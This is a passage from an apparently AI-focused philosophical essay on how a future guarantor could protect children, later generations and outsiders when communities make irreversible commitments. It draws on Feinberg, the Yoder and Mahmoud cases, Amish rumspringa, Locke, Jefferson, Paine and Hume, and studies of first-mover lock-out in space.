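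It would be better to require that alterations wear off by themselves, in the spirit of Humboldt's time limits. After ten years the believer would return to an ordinary state of mind and could renew the alteration, as often as they liked, for the rest of their life. But they could not be certain now of what they will choose then, and for some believers that certainty is the whole purpose of the alteration. Automatic expiry also works badly for the merging community, because it would break up a joined mind that may no longer want to be several people.

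## What must be kept open for children born into the group?

The founders of a closed community agreed to its rules and may leave if the rules turn out badly, but a child born there never agreed to them. A six-year-old who hates the creed cannot move out without losing their parents, and by the time they are eighteen, the community has shaped how they will decide whether to stay. Even Kukathas, who relies on the freedom to leave to protect members, admits that his scheme leaves children "at the mercy of their groups" (quoted in Baccarini and Perhat).

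In every kind of community, adults have to make choices for young children. The dispute is about how far those choices may shape the child's adult life.

### Rights held in trust

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known answer in his essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). Some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted, belong to children and adults alike, while others, such as the right to choose a religion, take an adult's judgement to exercise. Feinberg argued that these adult rights are held in trust for children until they grow up, and that other people can violate them before then. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down a pavement, but anyone who cut off the baby's legs would violate its right to do so later. *Child’s Right to an Open Future* (2001), an article on the philosophy of education, describes Feinberg's comparison with a trustee, who guards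 these rights partly against the child and presumably partly against the parents.

Feinberg was less clear about how much has to stay open. He sometimes wrote that children should reach adulthood with as many options as possible, and sometimes only that "certain key options" should remain. Joseph Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014) sets out three readings. The strong reading requires parents to keep open everything an adult would have a right to choose. The moderate reading requires only a reasonable range of options. The weak reading gives children a claim only to develop the capacity to choose, which hardly any philosopher disputes.

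Millum argues that Feinberg's method leads to the strong reading, because it starts from the rights of adults and gives no reason to protect some of their options over others. But that reading has implausible results. Suppose a sect admits only people it baptised as infants. Graeme declines to have his baby daughter baptised, which closes that religion to her for good. Shamina takes a job in another city, where her musical son's new school has no music lessons. Neither parent seems to have wronged their child. Millum finds the moderate reading more plausible, but finds nothing in Feinberg's essay to show which options belong in the range. In *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) concludes that the supposed right is no help, because the child's interests and other uncontroversial rights already support whatever is sound in it.

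Claudia Mills had earlier questioned, in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003), whether any upbringing could be open in Feinberg's sense. A child who spends hours at the piano has less time for football, and one who samples a little of everything may never find out what it is like to be devoted to something. Whole ways of life exclude one another too. Modern society offers far more careers and beliefs than an Amish settlement does, but it does not offer an Amish childhood. Someone raised outside the Amish can in principle join one of their churches at twenty-five, but very few people do, and those who do will not have grown up in it. A guarantor that only counted options would nearly always favour the larger society.

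These criticisms leave a guarantor without a formula, but it could still rank losses by whether anyone could repair them once the child turns eighteen. Damage to the body, or to the ability to doubt, would rank far above a childhood without algebra if a superb tutor can teach algebra to a willing adult in a few months. Irreversibility can't settle the matter alone, since Graeme's refusal was also irreversible, and a guarantor would still have to judge how much the child lost. But it is a reasonable place to start, and it would allow a guarantor to leave most of an upbringing alone.

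### The case for parents and communities

Feinberg expected parents to pass on their values by teaching and example. Millum adds that parents who made no attempt to shape a child's moral character would be failing the child. Sharing a way of life with their children is also among the most important things many people will ever do. Parents who believe that their faith is true and that their child's soul depends on it have the same reason to teach it that other parents have to teach road safety, which is to protect the child.

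A community also needs children in order to last. A guarantor that let people found a low-technology community, then spent years telling their children about the attractions of life outside, would in effect be permitting the community for one generation. Some goods also need an early start, such as fluency in a sacred language or a faith that a person never had to reason their way into. Outsiders can't easily acquire these later, so a closed upbringing opens some possibilities too.

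Schooling for independence is not neutral either. Ben-Porath cites the political theorist William Galston's worry that children who learn this kind of autonomy at school will carry it into their personal lives and become less able to live by their deepest beliefs. Outsiders who were sure they were improving children's prospects have also done terrible things. For more than a century, Canada sent Indigenous children to residential schools, where staff suppressed their languages, many children suffered abuse and thousands died.

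These points are a strong argument against forcing parents to be neutral, even if neutrality were possible, but a weaker argument for letting parents control everything a child hears until adulthood. Most parents who want to share a faith want their child to hold it sincerely, which seems compatible with the child knowing that other people live differently. But parents who believe that leaving means damnation may want their child never to be able to leave, and no rule that protects the child will satisfy those who do.

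### The Amish children of Wisconsin

In Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much schooling a religious community may withhold from its children. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Jonas Yoder and two other Amish fathers withdrew their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, after the eighth grade, and were each fined five dollars. The fathers believed that high school would teach competition and worldly success at the age when Amish children learn farm work and prepare to join the church.

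The Court ruled for the parents. According to Oyez Oyez Oh Yay, a website of case summaries, Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Amish had never been known to commit crimes, receive public assistance or be unemployed, and that nothing showed any danger to the children's health or safety. He also found it speculative that those who left would become a burden on society. These points address taxpayers' concerns better than children's, since someone can be self-supporting and still regret having had no chance to study medicine. Justice Byron White agreed with the result but, according to Morgan (1986), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, pointed out that many Amish children gave up the faith as adults and then needed to support themselves in the wider society.

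Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because two of the three children had not testified. Frieda Yoder, who was fifteen, had testified that she shared her family's objection to high school, so he agreed with the judgment in her case. He wrote that a child might want to become a pianist or an astronaut, and would have to break with the Amish tradition to do so. Foster (2009), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, quotes his view that "the children themselves have constitutionally protectible interests", and notes that three of his colleagues explicitly disagreed. Justice Potter Stewart replied that nothing in the record suggested that the children's beliefs differed from their parents'. That was true, but nobody had questioned two of the children, so the record was poor evidence of what they thought.

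Douglas's remedy is limited because a court that asks a fourteen-year-old what they want will often hear what the family taught them to want, especially if the parents are in the room. Still, asking helps the child who already disagrees. The idea of asking children has become more widely accepted since 1972. The 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form their own views a right to express them in matters that affect them. Most countries have ratified it, but the United States has not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*.

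### From Yoder to Mahmoud

Lower courts often treated *Yoder* as a special case about the Amish until the U.S. Supreme Court applied it much more broadly in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). The school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, had introduced storybooks with gay and transgender themes for children from kindergarten to fifth grade. The board at first let parents withdraw their children from those lessons, but ended this within a year because too many were asking to do so. Parents of several faiths sued, and the Court ordered the board, by six votes to three, to notify them of such lessons and let their children opt out while the case continued.

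Under Mahmoud, a government burdens parents' religious exercise if it makes their children attend instruction that poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs the parents want to instil. The school board must then show that its policy serves an interest of the highest order and is narrowly tailored to it. The Court rejected the board's argument that the lessons merely exposed children to ideas their parents disliked, because teachers had instructions to reinforce the books' viewpoint. It added that "exposure" was the wrong test anyway. The Court also rejected the argument that parents could pay for a private school or teach at home.

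The law professor L. Joe Dunman observes that the Court based this right on the free exercise of religion alone, and on a small collection of its own decisions (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dunman on Mahmoud v. Taylor's Unanswered Questions*, 2026). Mahmoud would therefore be little help to a low-technology community with secular reasons for its ban, even if that community cared about its way of life as much as the Amish do about theirs.

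The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026) extended the principle to what schools may keep from parents. California required school staff to get a child's consent before telling the parents about the child's gender identity. In an interim order, the Court sided with parents who objected. Education Week (2026) quotes its view that the policies intruded on religious exercise more than the storybooks had. California argued that it was protecting students' safety and privacy. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court hands California parents win over secret gender transition policy* reports the Court's reply that the policies cut out "the primary protectors of children's best interests: their parents". Douglas wanted courts to hear from the child separately, but Mirabelli makes it harder for a state to let a child keep anything confidential from parents.

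Courts have been less willing to extend Mahmoud to medicine. New York ended its religious exemption from school vaccination in 2019, after the worst American measles outbreak in more than 25 years, and later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000. The schools and some parents sued and lost. In December 2025 the Supreme Court set that judgment aside and told the appeals court to reconsider it in light of Mahmoud. *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review Forum, calls this the first time the Court had ever set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions. Six months later, in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), the Second Circuit ruled against the schools and parents again, holding that Mahmoud did not change the result. The case is only a partial precedent for protecting children from their own community,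 because vaccination also protects the neighbours. A court's ruling on a treatment that benefits only the child would be harder to predict.

### A lawsuit after the fact

Children rarely sue over their schooling, so complaints usually come from adults who have left the group. Yohanan Lowen and Clara Wasserstein grew up in the Tash community, a Hasidic Jewish group in Boisbriand, north of Montreal. They left as adults with almost no secular education and little French or English, which made it very hard to find work. They asked the Quebec Superior Court to declare that the province and the community's schools had violated their right to an education.

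In December 2020 the court refused. Quebec had by then changed its law to supervise home-schooled children more closely, including those in Tash, and the judge saw no practical need for the declaration. The reform may well have helped the next generation more than a court ruling would have, but it did nothing for the two people who had brought the case. Children don't know what their schooling leaves out, and by the time they find out as adults, their school years are over and the rules may have changed. Complaints would therefore reach a guarantor too late, so it would have to check on children while they are still children.

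### Why so many Amish stay

The Amish seem to offer their children a real choice. They baptise only people old enough to ask for it. From about sixteen, young people enter rumspringa, Pennsylvania German for "running around", which lasts until they join the church or marry, usually by their early twenties. Most go on living with their parents and spend their free time with Amish friends, though some buy phones, drive or go to parties. The church does not formally shun those who leave before baptism, but people who break their baptismal vows can lose normal contact with their families.

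The Young Center at Elizabethtown College, which publishes the standard Amish population estimates, reports that about 85 percent or more of Amish children eventually join the church. The rate varies by group. In *An Amish Paradox* (2010), a study of the large settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, Charles Hurst and David McConnell found that one of the strictest groups kept well over nine in ten of its children, while the more permissive New Order Amish kept closer to six in ten.

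Steven Mazie argued in *Consenting Adults? Amish Rumspringa and the Quandary of Exit in Liberalism* (2005) that rumspringa is a weak exit option. Young people choose with an eighth-grade education and little preparation for any life but the one they know. They mostly sample the outside world through its parties, which teach them little about studying, working or raising a family there. The people they love are also waiting for them to come back. Still, rumspringa gives them a formal right to leave and some time to use it, which is more than many closed groups allow.

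A retention rate of 85 percent cannot show whether Mazie is right. Three communities could each keep 85 of their 100 young adults for different reasons. In the first, everyone could leave easily and only 15 want to. In the second, 45 want to leave, but 30 of them lack the money or training. In the third, everyone could leave, but most have never been able to form the wish. If an outside fund then paid for housing and education, the number leaving would rise to 45 in the second community and stay at 15 in the other two. Detecting the third kind of community would require changing what the children hear and waiting some years to see whether more of them left.

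Limited evidence links schooling to whether people leave strict religious groups. In a 1994 study of Amish people in northern Indiana, Thomas Meyers found that those who had gone to public schools were more likely to leave than those who had gone to Amish schools. But more devout parents may have preferred Amish schools, so the schools may not have caused the difference. Strict groups' high retention rates are also hard to interpret. Strictness could make life in the group more meaningful, make the outside world more frightening, or drive waverers into milder churches before they have children.

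### Three childhoods

The Amish children in Yoder lived among neighbours who drove cars and went to high school. In the **fixed-creed community**, an AI tutor could answer every question a child asks, rewrite her books, and detect her first signs of doubt. Shlegeris's congregation would raise its children in roughly this way. Such a child might reason brilliantly about everything except the creed, which is a difficulty for critics of Feinberg such as Millum. He holds that brainwashing wrongs a child if it leaves her unable to think for herself, but carefully filtering what she learns need not do that.

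But it does usually need to deceive her. Millum thinks that children who can partly think for themselves deserve some of the protection from manipulation that adults have. A guarantor could act on this by letting the community choose the syllabus but requiring AI tutors to answer sincere questions truthfully. The tutor could say that the community believes the Earth is young, but if the child asked whether geologists agree, it would have to say that they do not.

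Parents in the **merging community** might want to join a child's mind with AI at the age of two, when the brain adapts most easily. Feinberg's example of the baby's legs fits this case much better than it fits schooling. Millum objects that the example shows little about options, because the baby already has a right to an intact body and would lose a whole capacity. Both points apply to a merged child, since the procedure changes its brain and may leave nobody who could later decide to live separately. Mianna Lotz, in *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2006), notes that people have also invoked the open future against cloning and genetic engineering, but are far from agreeing on how such interventions threaten it. Merging seems to threaten it more clearly than most of these do.

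Merged parents have a serious objection to making their child wait until eighteen to merge. An unmerged child in a merged family would be somewhat like a hearing child whose parents share a language it can never learn. The child might be lonely growing up, and perhaps merge less successfully afterwards. A removable device that lets the child talk with its parents' shared mind, without storing the child's memories or thinking for the child, would partly address these problems.

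In the low-technology community, the easiest cases are medical. A child who dies of a curable infection has no future to keep open, and a guarantor could send a doctor without teaching anyone to use a computer. Ageing is harder, because if people outside live for centuries, the community will see a treatment for ageing as exactly the kind of technology it renounced. But as long as the treatment works equally well on adults, the child loses nothing by deciding later. Skills can also wait if adults can still learn them. The parents in Yoder withheld only a year or two of school, whereas the gap between a future farm and the society around it could be enormous. Patient teaching could perhaps close even that gap for a young adult who wanted to learn, but not for one who had never learned to read.

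### Minds designed to agree

A community could also avoid having unwilling children by creating members who are certain to be willing. It might select embryos for obedience, or build digital minds that love its creed from the start. It would not need to filter what these members hear, because they would return even after reading every book, meeting every critic and visiting every other community.

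A right to an open future gives children little protection if the community designs their minds. Feinberg wanted education to help each child choose the life that best fits their "native endowment and matured disposition". If the community designed the endowment, the community's life will be the best fit. Millum argues that adults have no right that others leave their preferences alone, so nobody can violate such a right in advance by shaping a child's preferences. The designed mind could also hardly complain that it would have been better off without the design, because it would not have existed. Parfit made this problem famous in discussing future generations.

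Ordinary parents also try to raise children who share their values, but they often fail, because the child has a temperament nobody picked and enough independence to surprise them. Designing a child's traits could remove any chance that the child will come to disagree. Nozick's thought experiment rules out such designs, and a guarantor could adopt a similar rule for real communities. The rule would have to allow for degree, since a community may reasonably prefer kind or patient children, and those traits might make them slightly more likely to stay.

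One possible test is whether any evidence or experience could lead such a mind to leave. For a digital mind, the guarantor might start several copies, raise them in different places and see whether they all ended up with the same creed. That would create new people for an experiment, and duties to them, so examining the design beforehand would be better if anyone can do it reliably. If no course of life would change the mind's allegiance, its agreement is evidence only of what its makers wanted. The community might still treat it well, and it might be happy, but the community could not use its contentment as evidence that the creed suits those who live under it, or count its vote against a member who wants change.

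### Rules on upbringing and their costs

No single rule covers all these children. The table compares four that a guarantor might enforce as minimum standards.

| Rule | What the child gains | Whom it fails | What the community gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory class about other communities | Knowledge that other lives exist and how to reach them | A child who has learned to distrust the teacher | Control over part of what children hear |
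| Adviser outside the family | Someone to tell about doubts or abuse | A child too frightened to talk | Parents' knowledge of everything that troubles their child |
| Offer at adulthood, with a trial period | Experience of ordinary life outside before any vow | A young adult who can no longer want to leave | Some of each generation |
| Ban on irreversible alteration | A body and mind that can still choose | A mind designed from the start | Early merging and engineered faith |

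Alexander's UniGov would run a compulsory class, but under American law parents might well win the right to opt out. An effective class would often undermine what some parents teach, and the parents keenest to withdraw their children would tend to be those whose children most needed it. A guarantor would therefore have to refuse opt-outs. In return, it could keep the class short and plain, show the failures of outside life as well as its pleasures, and let the community send someone to respond. Even this class would violate a creed that forbids hearing about other religions.

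The adviser faces the objection that succeeded in Mirabelli. Parents know their child far better than a visitor does, and a stranger who keeps secrets with a nine-year-old is alarming in any community. But a child who wants to discuss leaving can't do so safely if the adviser tells the parents everything. A workable compromise might be for parents to know the adviser and what the adviser may discuss, while the conversations stay private. The adviser would not raise the subject of leaving with young children but would answer if they raised it.

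Ben-Porath would focus help with leaving on adults and interfere less with children's education, which favours the third rule. A trial period could keep the best feature of rumspringa, that young people go before they have made any vow. Placing them in an ordinary household with work or study could correct the weakness Mazie identified. If the trial is optional, asking for it may look like disloyalty, but a compulsory trial forces young people who are happy at home to leave. A visit of a few weeks for everyone, followed by an optional year, would make it somewhat easier for the hesitant to go without seeming disloyal, and would disrupt the others fairly little.

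The ban on alteration needs an exception for treatment a child would need wherever they lived, such as surgery for a heart defect. Otherwise it seems the easiest of the four rules to justify, since parents only have to wait. The other three rules also depend on it, because they are worthless to someone who can no longer use them.

How much an effective offer shrinks a community depends largely on its birth rate. If couples have *n* children on average and nobody joins from outside, the community keeps its size as long as a share of at least 2/*n* stay. The Young Center puts the Amish average at five or more children, so the Amish could lose 60 percent of each generation without shrinking. At 85 percent retention, they more than double each generation. A community with two children per couple shrinks if anyone leaves. If 15 percent of each generation leave, only a fifth of its original numbers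 remain after ten generations. It could have larger families or look for converts, but the guarantor would not let it maintain its numbers by keeping children who want to leave.

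## Can a founding generation bind the members who come later?

A community may last for centuries if enough of its children stay. Its members will then be adults with every ordinary right, living under a rule that people they never met made permanent. Philosophers and politicians argued about this kind of authority in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when they debated whether a parliament or a constitution could bind people not yet born, and both sides assumed that the founders would die.

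### Locke, Jefferson and Paine

The English philosopher John Locke holds in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people come under a government only by their own consent. A man must keep his own promises, but he cannot bind his children by them, because a grown son is as free as his father was. Until the son comes of age, he is under his father's authority and is not a subject of any government. Locke gives the example of a boy born in France to English parents, who may choose his government when he comes of age. Locke argues that if this boy can choose, so can a boy born anywhere else.

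Locke allows a large exception for inherited land. A father may leave his land on condition that his son joins the commonwealth, and since states do not let anyone carry off part of their territory, heirs who want the land usually have to join. Because they consent one at a time, as each comes of age, nobody notices, and people wrongly conclude that they were born subjects. A community that owned all its land could use this exception to bind nearly everyone. In *Farewell to Westphalia*, Hope and Ludlow (2025) worry about a modern version in communities that run on blockchains, which are shared digital records. A member might pay into the community's retirement scheme for a lifetime and hold all their savings in its currency, which could be worthless elsewhere. Some members would be born into this arrangement without ever choosing it.

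Locke's theory gives founders less freedom to leave than it gives their children. Someone who merely lives on the land can sell it and go, but someone who has expressly agreed to join can never leave unless the government dissolves or expels them from the community. The first members of the fixed-creed community would have to stay for life, which might be thousands of years, while their children could leave.

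Thomas Jefferson thought nobody had ever asked whether one generation could bind another. In his letter of September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he imagines that two French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest took all the rent in France. He argues that the living French would not have to hand their country to the Genoese, because their right to the land comes from nature, not from their predecessors. The earth, he writes, belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it and enjoy what it produces, but may not burden it with debts for the next. He concludes that no society can make a perpetual constitution, or even a perpetual law.

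Jefferson then uses a French table of deaths to calculate that half of the adults alive at any moment will be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concludes that every law and constitution should expire after about 19 years. He argues that a power of repeal would not work as well, because factions, bribery and unequal representation often stop a majority from repealing a law it dislikes.

Even without corruption, the outcome can depend on what happens by default when neither side has a majority. Suppose 40 percent of a community's adults want to keep its creed, 35 percent want to drop it and 25 percent don't vote. The creed stays if repealing it requires a majority of all adults, but it lapses if renewing it requires one, even though more people support it than oppose it. Making rules expire unless renewed therefore gives later members more power, but it can also end a rule they would rather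 have kept.

In *The Rights of Man* (1791), Thomas Paine attacks the politician Edmund Burke for relying on a declaration in which Parliament had submitted itself and its posterity to William and Mary for ever. Paine calls this "governing beyond the grave" and says that no generation owns the next. But he does not think old laws need to lapse, because the living could repeal them and have not, which passes for consent. The living cannot give this kind of consent to a clause that forbids repeal.

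Paine's test seems the most useful of the three for a guarantor. A low-technology community passes if any generation could lift its ban, even if none ever does. A fixed-creed community whose AI systems would refuse to revise the creed, whatever the members wanted, fails even if it lasts as long as the first and its members are equally content.

### What the living may owe the dead

Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) describes society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. The living are more like tenants than owners, and should not pull down what earlier people built and later people will need. This is a good argument against carelessness but a weaker one for letting founders bind later members, because the unborn are partners too, and a generation that permanently closes an option looks rather like a reckless tenant. Burke also thought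 that a state must be able to change in order to preserve itself.

James Madison's reply to Jefferson, quoted in *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, is harder to dismiss. Madison says the earth in its natural state may belong to the living, but the dead have improved it. People who enjoy those improvements have an obligation to the dead, and can meet it only by carrying out their wishes. In the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, the law professor Ilan Wurman applies this argument to the US Constitution, which he treats as one of the inherited improvements.

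Later members of the low-technology community might well owe its founders a good deal for drained fields and a peaceful town, but that debt is limited. If the community grows by 3 percent a year and equips each new member as well as the last, then after 100 years the founders will have built only about a nineteenth of what it has, even if nothing they built has worn out. That contribution hardly entitles them to settle every question permanently. Nor can the debt justify holding people who want to leave, since they give up most of the benefits when they go.

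Stability is probably a better reason for keeping inherited rules. Hume points out in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that people are born and die every hour, so no government would be stable unless newcomers generally conformed to the one they found. Each generation could choose its own government if human generations replaced one another all at once, as silkworms and butterflies do. People marry, build houses and lend money on the assumption that the rules will hold. A neighbour may also rely on a community's promise to stay peaceful, and would have much less reason to if the next generation could cancel it.

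These benefits are a much stronger reason to let rules continue until somebody changes them than to make rules that nobody can change. Hume feared violent innovation, but he accepted that every human institution needs some innovation.

### Hume's sleeping passenger

Founders could answer that later members agree to the creed by staying. Locke thought that anyone who lodges in a country for a week, or even travels on its roads, tacitly consents to obey its laws, though he denied that this makes them a member. Hume replied that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off, and who therefore doesn't consent to the captain's authority by remaining aboard. Hume added that staying can express consent only if people believe their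 allegiance is a matter of choice, and that most people think they owe it by birth.

Hume argued that a poor peasant who has no realistic way to leave his country does not consent to its government by staying. A guarantor that made exit realistic would remove that obstacle for later members. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws. A young member who lives outside the group for some years and then returns is in much the same position. Staying without ever having left is weaker evidence of consent, but still stronger than the peasant's staying.

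Even if a member can leave safely, another difficulty remains. Hume's passenger is on somebody else's ship, but by Jefferson's reasoning a person born in a community has as much claim to the place as anyone else living there. Telling her to accept the creed or leave assumes that the place belongs to the founders. They could reasonably say this to a guest, but if they or their AI judge say it to a third-generation member, they are asking her to give up her home so that somebody else's choice can stand. A right to leave would free her from the creed without showing that she should be the one to go.

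### A community after a hundred years

Suppose 1,000 adults start a community that grows by 3 percent a year through births alone. The guarantor reserves 500 places outside for anyone who leaves. The table shows the results if nobody has used a place yet and life extension has kept all the founders alive.

| Years since founding | Members | Founders' share of members | Reserved places per 100 members |
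|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 50 |
| 25 | 2,090 | 48% | 24 |
| 50 | 4,380 | 23% | 11 |
| 100 | 19,200 | 5% | 2.6 |
| 200 | 369,000 | 0.3% | 0.1 |

If the founders die at the usual ages, nobody alive after 100 years will have made the choice. Paine's objection would then apply in full to an AI judge that still gave the founders' verdicts, because it would be governing about 19,200 people on behalf of the dead.

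If the founders are all alive, the old arguments need some revision. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025) observes that death has always been a natural brake on entrenched values and power, and this community no longer has that brake. The founders are now about 5 percent of its members, or 10 percent of those over 21, but they may still hold every office because they got there first and never have to leave. Jefferson's time limit on laws would never arrive, since it comes when most of the adults who made the law are dead. Paine mocked the Parliament of 1688 for trying to bind posterity by saying that it might as well have voted to live for ever, but these founders can both bind later members and live for ever themselves.

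The founders can also rightly say that they are among the living. But neither Jefferson nor Paine gives any living person more authority than another, so the founders have a claim to a tenth of the adult vote and no special claim to the offices. A guarantor could also replace Jefferson's time limit with one that doesn't depend on death, under which a law lapses once the people who agreed to it are no longer a majority of adults. In this community that would take about 45 years.

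The reserve runs short even sooner. At the founding it has 500 places, enough for half the members. If 15 percent of the members wanted to leave at once, there would be enough places for about the first 40 years. After 100 years, nearly 2,900 people would want those 500 places, even though nobody had changed the rule that lets them leave.

### How the right to leave expires

The right to exit can lapse without anyone repealing it, either because reserves are full or because language and skills have changed. The founders remember the world they left, but their great-grandchildren may speak a dialect that nobody outside understands and practise trades that nobody outside needs. Bodies can also diverge. Later members of the merging community might depend on equipment that only their community makes, while people outside the low-technology community might have given up biological bodies. A superintelligence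 could translate, teach and treat people, so these changes would make leaving stranger and slower, but perhaps not impossible.

The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel, and no guarantor can lift that limit. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that about three galaxies move permanently out of our reach each year. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02 percent of the roughly 20 billion galaxies we could still affect, and a delay of a billion years would lose about 20 percent. After some 150 billion years, nothing could travel from our small group of galaxies to any other.

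Settlers who might want to come back face a tighter limit. Ord notes that even at the speed of light, a traveller could return only from half the distance they could reach. The proportion is the same for slower ships that travel at the same constant speed both ways. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so a ship can return from only an eighth of the region it can reach. A community that settled in the other seven-eighths could not get back to its old home, even if it turned round on arrival. These figures assume that cosmic expansion will go on accelerating, which is the standard view, though Ord says that some evidence casts doubt on it.

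For settlers in nearby galaxies, exit becomes useless long before it becomes impossible. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* gives the example of NGC 300, a galaxy 6 million light years away, whose settlers could exchange about 2,770 messages with the Milky Way, each answering the last, before contact ended. It would remain physically possible for them to leave for billions of years. But every journey would take at least 6 million years by the clocks at home, and anyone leaving would have no recent information about their destination.

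A guarantor that stayed at home could do little for people in distant settlements. News that a settlement was holding members captive might take millions of years to arrive, and so might any response. Because punishment would come too late, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes that every ship leaving the solar system carry an AI system to prevent violations of only a few universal rules. A right to leave is not among those rules, so a guarantor that wanted to protect exit would do best to add it before the ships left. It should also tell members how long each offer of exit will remain practical.

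### Which remedies leave a commitment permanent

Renewal votes give later members the most control, so founders who want an unalterable creed cannot accept them. They might accept a narrower version without votes, in which each member decides at adulthood, and periodically afterward, whether to belong. Locke thought consent worked this way, with each person giving it separately in turn. The creed would never change, but the group could lose all its members if nobody renewed, leaving no one under the AI judge's authority.

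Expiry dates are also incompatible with a lock, but a community could still keep its creed for as long as any locked community does by renewing it every time. The guarantor would need temporary rules ready in case a renewal failed, so that members were not left without laws. For the merging community, the expiry date would have to come before the merger becomes irreversible, so it would protect nobody born afterwards.

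A community can keep a reserve of outside places for members who leave without changing its creed, so even one founded on a permanent commitment can accept this requirement. But the reserve has to grow as fast as the community. At 3 percent a year, 1,000 people become about 7 quadrillion in 1,000 years, and no supply of land could keep up for long, since even the space reachable by ships travelling at the speed of light grows only with the cube of time. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* suggests matching a settlement's resources to the number of people who move there, which leaves their descendants to share whatever the first arrivals received. A safer rule would require a community to set aside outside places for a fixed share of its new members before it expands. Parents may resent a rule that affects the size of their families, but growth at this rate has to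 stop anyway, and this rule would stop it before the places ran out.

Splitting off resolves the complaint of the member born on the ship, because she can reject the creed and keep part of her home. If 3,000 of the 19,200 members reject it, they could take a little under 16 percent of the land and wealth, and those who stayed would have as much per person as before. Splitting off threatens common ownership less than letting each departing member cash out, since the new community can also hold its share in common.

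Existing governments have rarely welcomed a right to split. Locke found many examples in history of people leaving to set up new commonwealths, but only while there was room, and Hume expected a prince to keep claiming his subjects even after they settled in an uninhabited region. A right to split would therefore need a guarantor. It would also need rules against abuse, because a group could threaten to split whenever it lost a vote, or demand the best land. A minimum size, a waiting period and an outside valuation would help with most of these problems, but not with a dispute over a single shrine that both sides hold sacred.

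Whether a permanent commitment can survive a split depends on what the founders made permanent. A creed that binds whoever belongs to the community can survive any number of splits, as long as somebody stays. But a split would break a vow that a whole valley will never contain a machine, or that every descendant will keep the faith. Such vows commit land and people that the founders had no right to commit, so the guarantor should refuse to enforce them from the start.

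## Which group choices take options away from outsiders?

An irreversible choice might take options away from people elsewhere even if every member of the community agrees to it and every child born there is free to leave. Tiebout's model of towns assumes that no town's services affect another town. A guarantor cannot assume that groups have no effect on each other, but it also cannot forbid every spillover, since almost anything a group does affects somebody. It would do better to ask whether outsiders can still do roughly what they could have done if the group had chosen differently.

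### Claiming what is scarce

A group can take an option from others just by getting there first. Researchers have studied this most closely for space, where an early arrival could choose first among orbits, radio frequencies and sites on the Moon. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, call this "soft lock-out" because it uses no force. They estimate that it would add $49 billion to $73 billion, or 5 to 7 percent, to the cost of about $1 trillion for a rival to build an equivalent presence in space. The extra cost would slow a rival down but not keep it out.

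The law might not prevent this. The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming territory on the Moon, but it also gives them control over the objects they put there, as the legal essay *Return to the Moon* (2026) points out. So a country may be able to fill a crater with equipment that nobody else can touch, even though it cannot own the crater.

If money can make up for the harm, the first arrival can pay compensation, perhaps into a fund for latecomers. A guarantor could also lease sites for a limited time or keep some in reserve. Compensation works less well when a place has no substitute. If the fixed-creed community declared a hill holy and closed it for ever, no payment would replace it for another faith that worshipped there, so the guarantor would have to protect shared access.

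Forethought worries that a free-for-all over distant stars would reward whoever burned the most energy to arrive first. Such a race could favour groups that want only to expand, and it could waste much of what everyone was racing for, though Forethought is unsure how much. A guarantor could remove most of the incentive to race by dividing the stars before anyone sets off.

### Power over other groups

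Stone and colleagues also consider "hard lock-out", in which the first mover puts interceptors in orbit to destroy rivals' rockets as they take off. They estimate that a system covering today's fixed launch sites would cost $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, or $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion over twenty years. The United States could afford this and is already pursuing a missile defence system with similar capabilities. Salter (2026) reports in *The tragedy of the orbital commons* that the United States confirmed in September 2026 that it has weapons in orbit. Fighting in orbit would also harm bystanders. When Russia blew up one of its own satellites, it scattered more than 1,500 trackable fragments, and the crew of the space station had to shelter in their capsules for two hours.

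Rivals could respond by launching many rockets at once, attacking the interceptors or threatening war on Earth. Stone and colleagues think there is about an 85 percent chance that growth in space gives the first mover a large lead, slightly increased by lock-out, from which others could still recover. They put about 5 percent on lock-out leading to complete domination, and the other 10 percent on a future where power in space just reflects power on Earth. In Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

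Five percent still seems high for an outcome nobody could reverse. The study concerns countries, but a community that controlled the only way into space would have the same advantage over its neighbours. Launch from Earth is a chokepoint, so a guarantor could put launch sites under common control, which would be much easier than watching everything people do in space.

A group can also gain bargaining power without weapons, by making itself unable to compromise. Suppose the fixed-creed community and a neighbour both want a valley that is worth 100 to each. They could split it and get 50 each, or fight without resolution and lose 20 each. If the creed forbids giving up any of the valley, and the community's AI judge can never amend the creed, the neighbour does best to hand over the whole valley, because getting 0 is better than losing 20. The neighbour then has a reason to adopt an unalterable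 creed of its own before the next dispute, in which case both would lose 20. The guarantor could avoid this by settling disputes as if both sides could compromise. The community could still believe that the valley was sacred, but it would get no extra land for locking in that belief.

### Growing faster than everyone else

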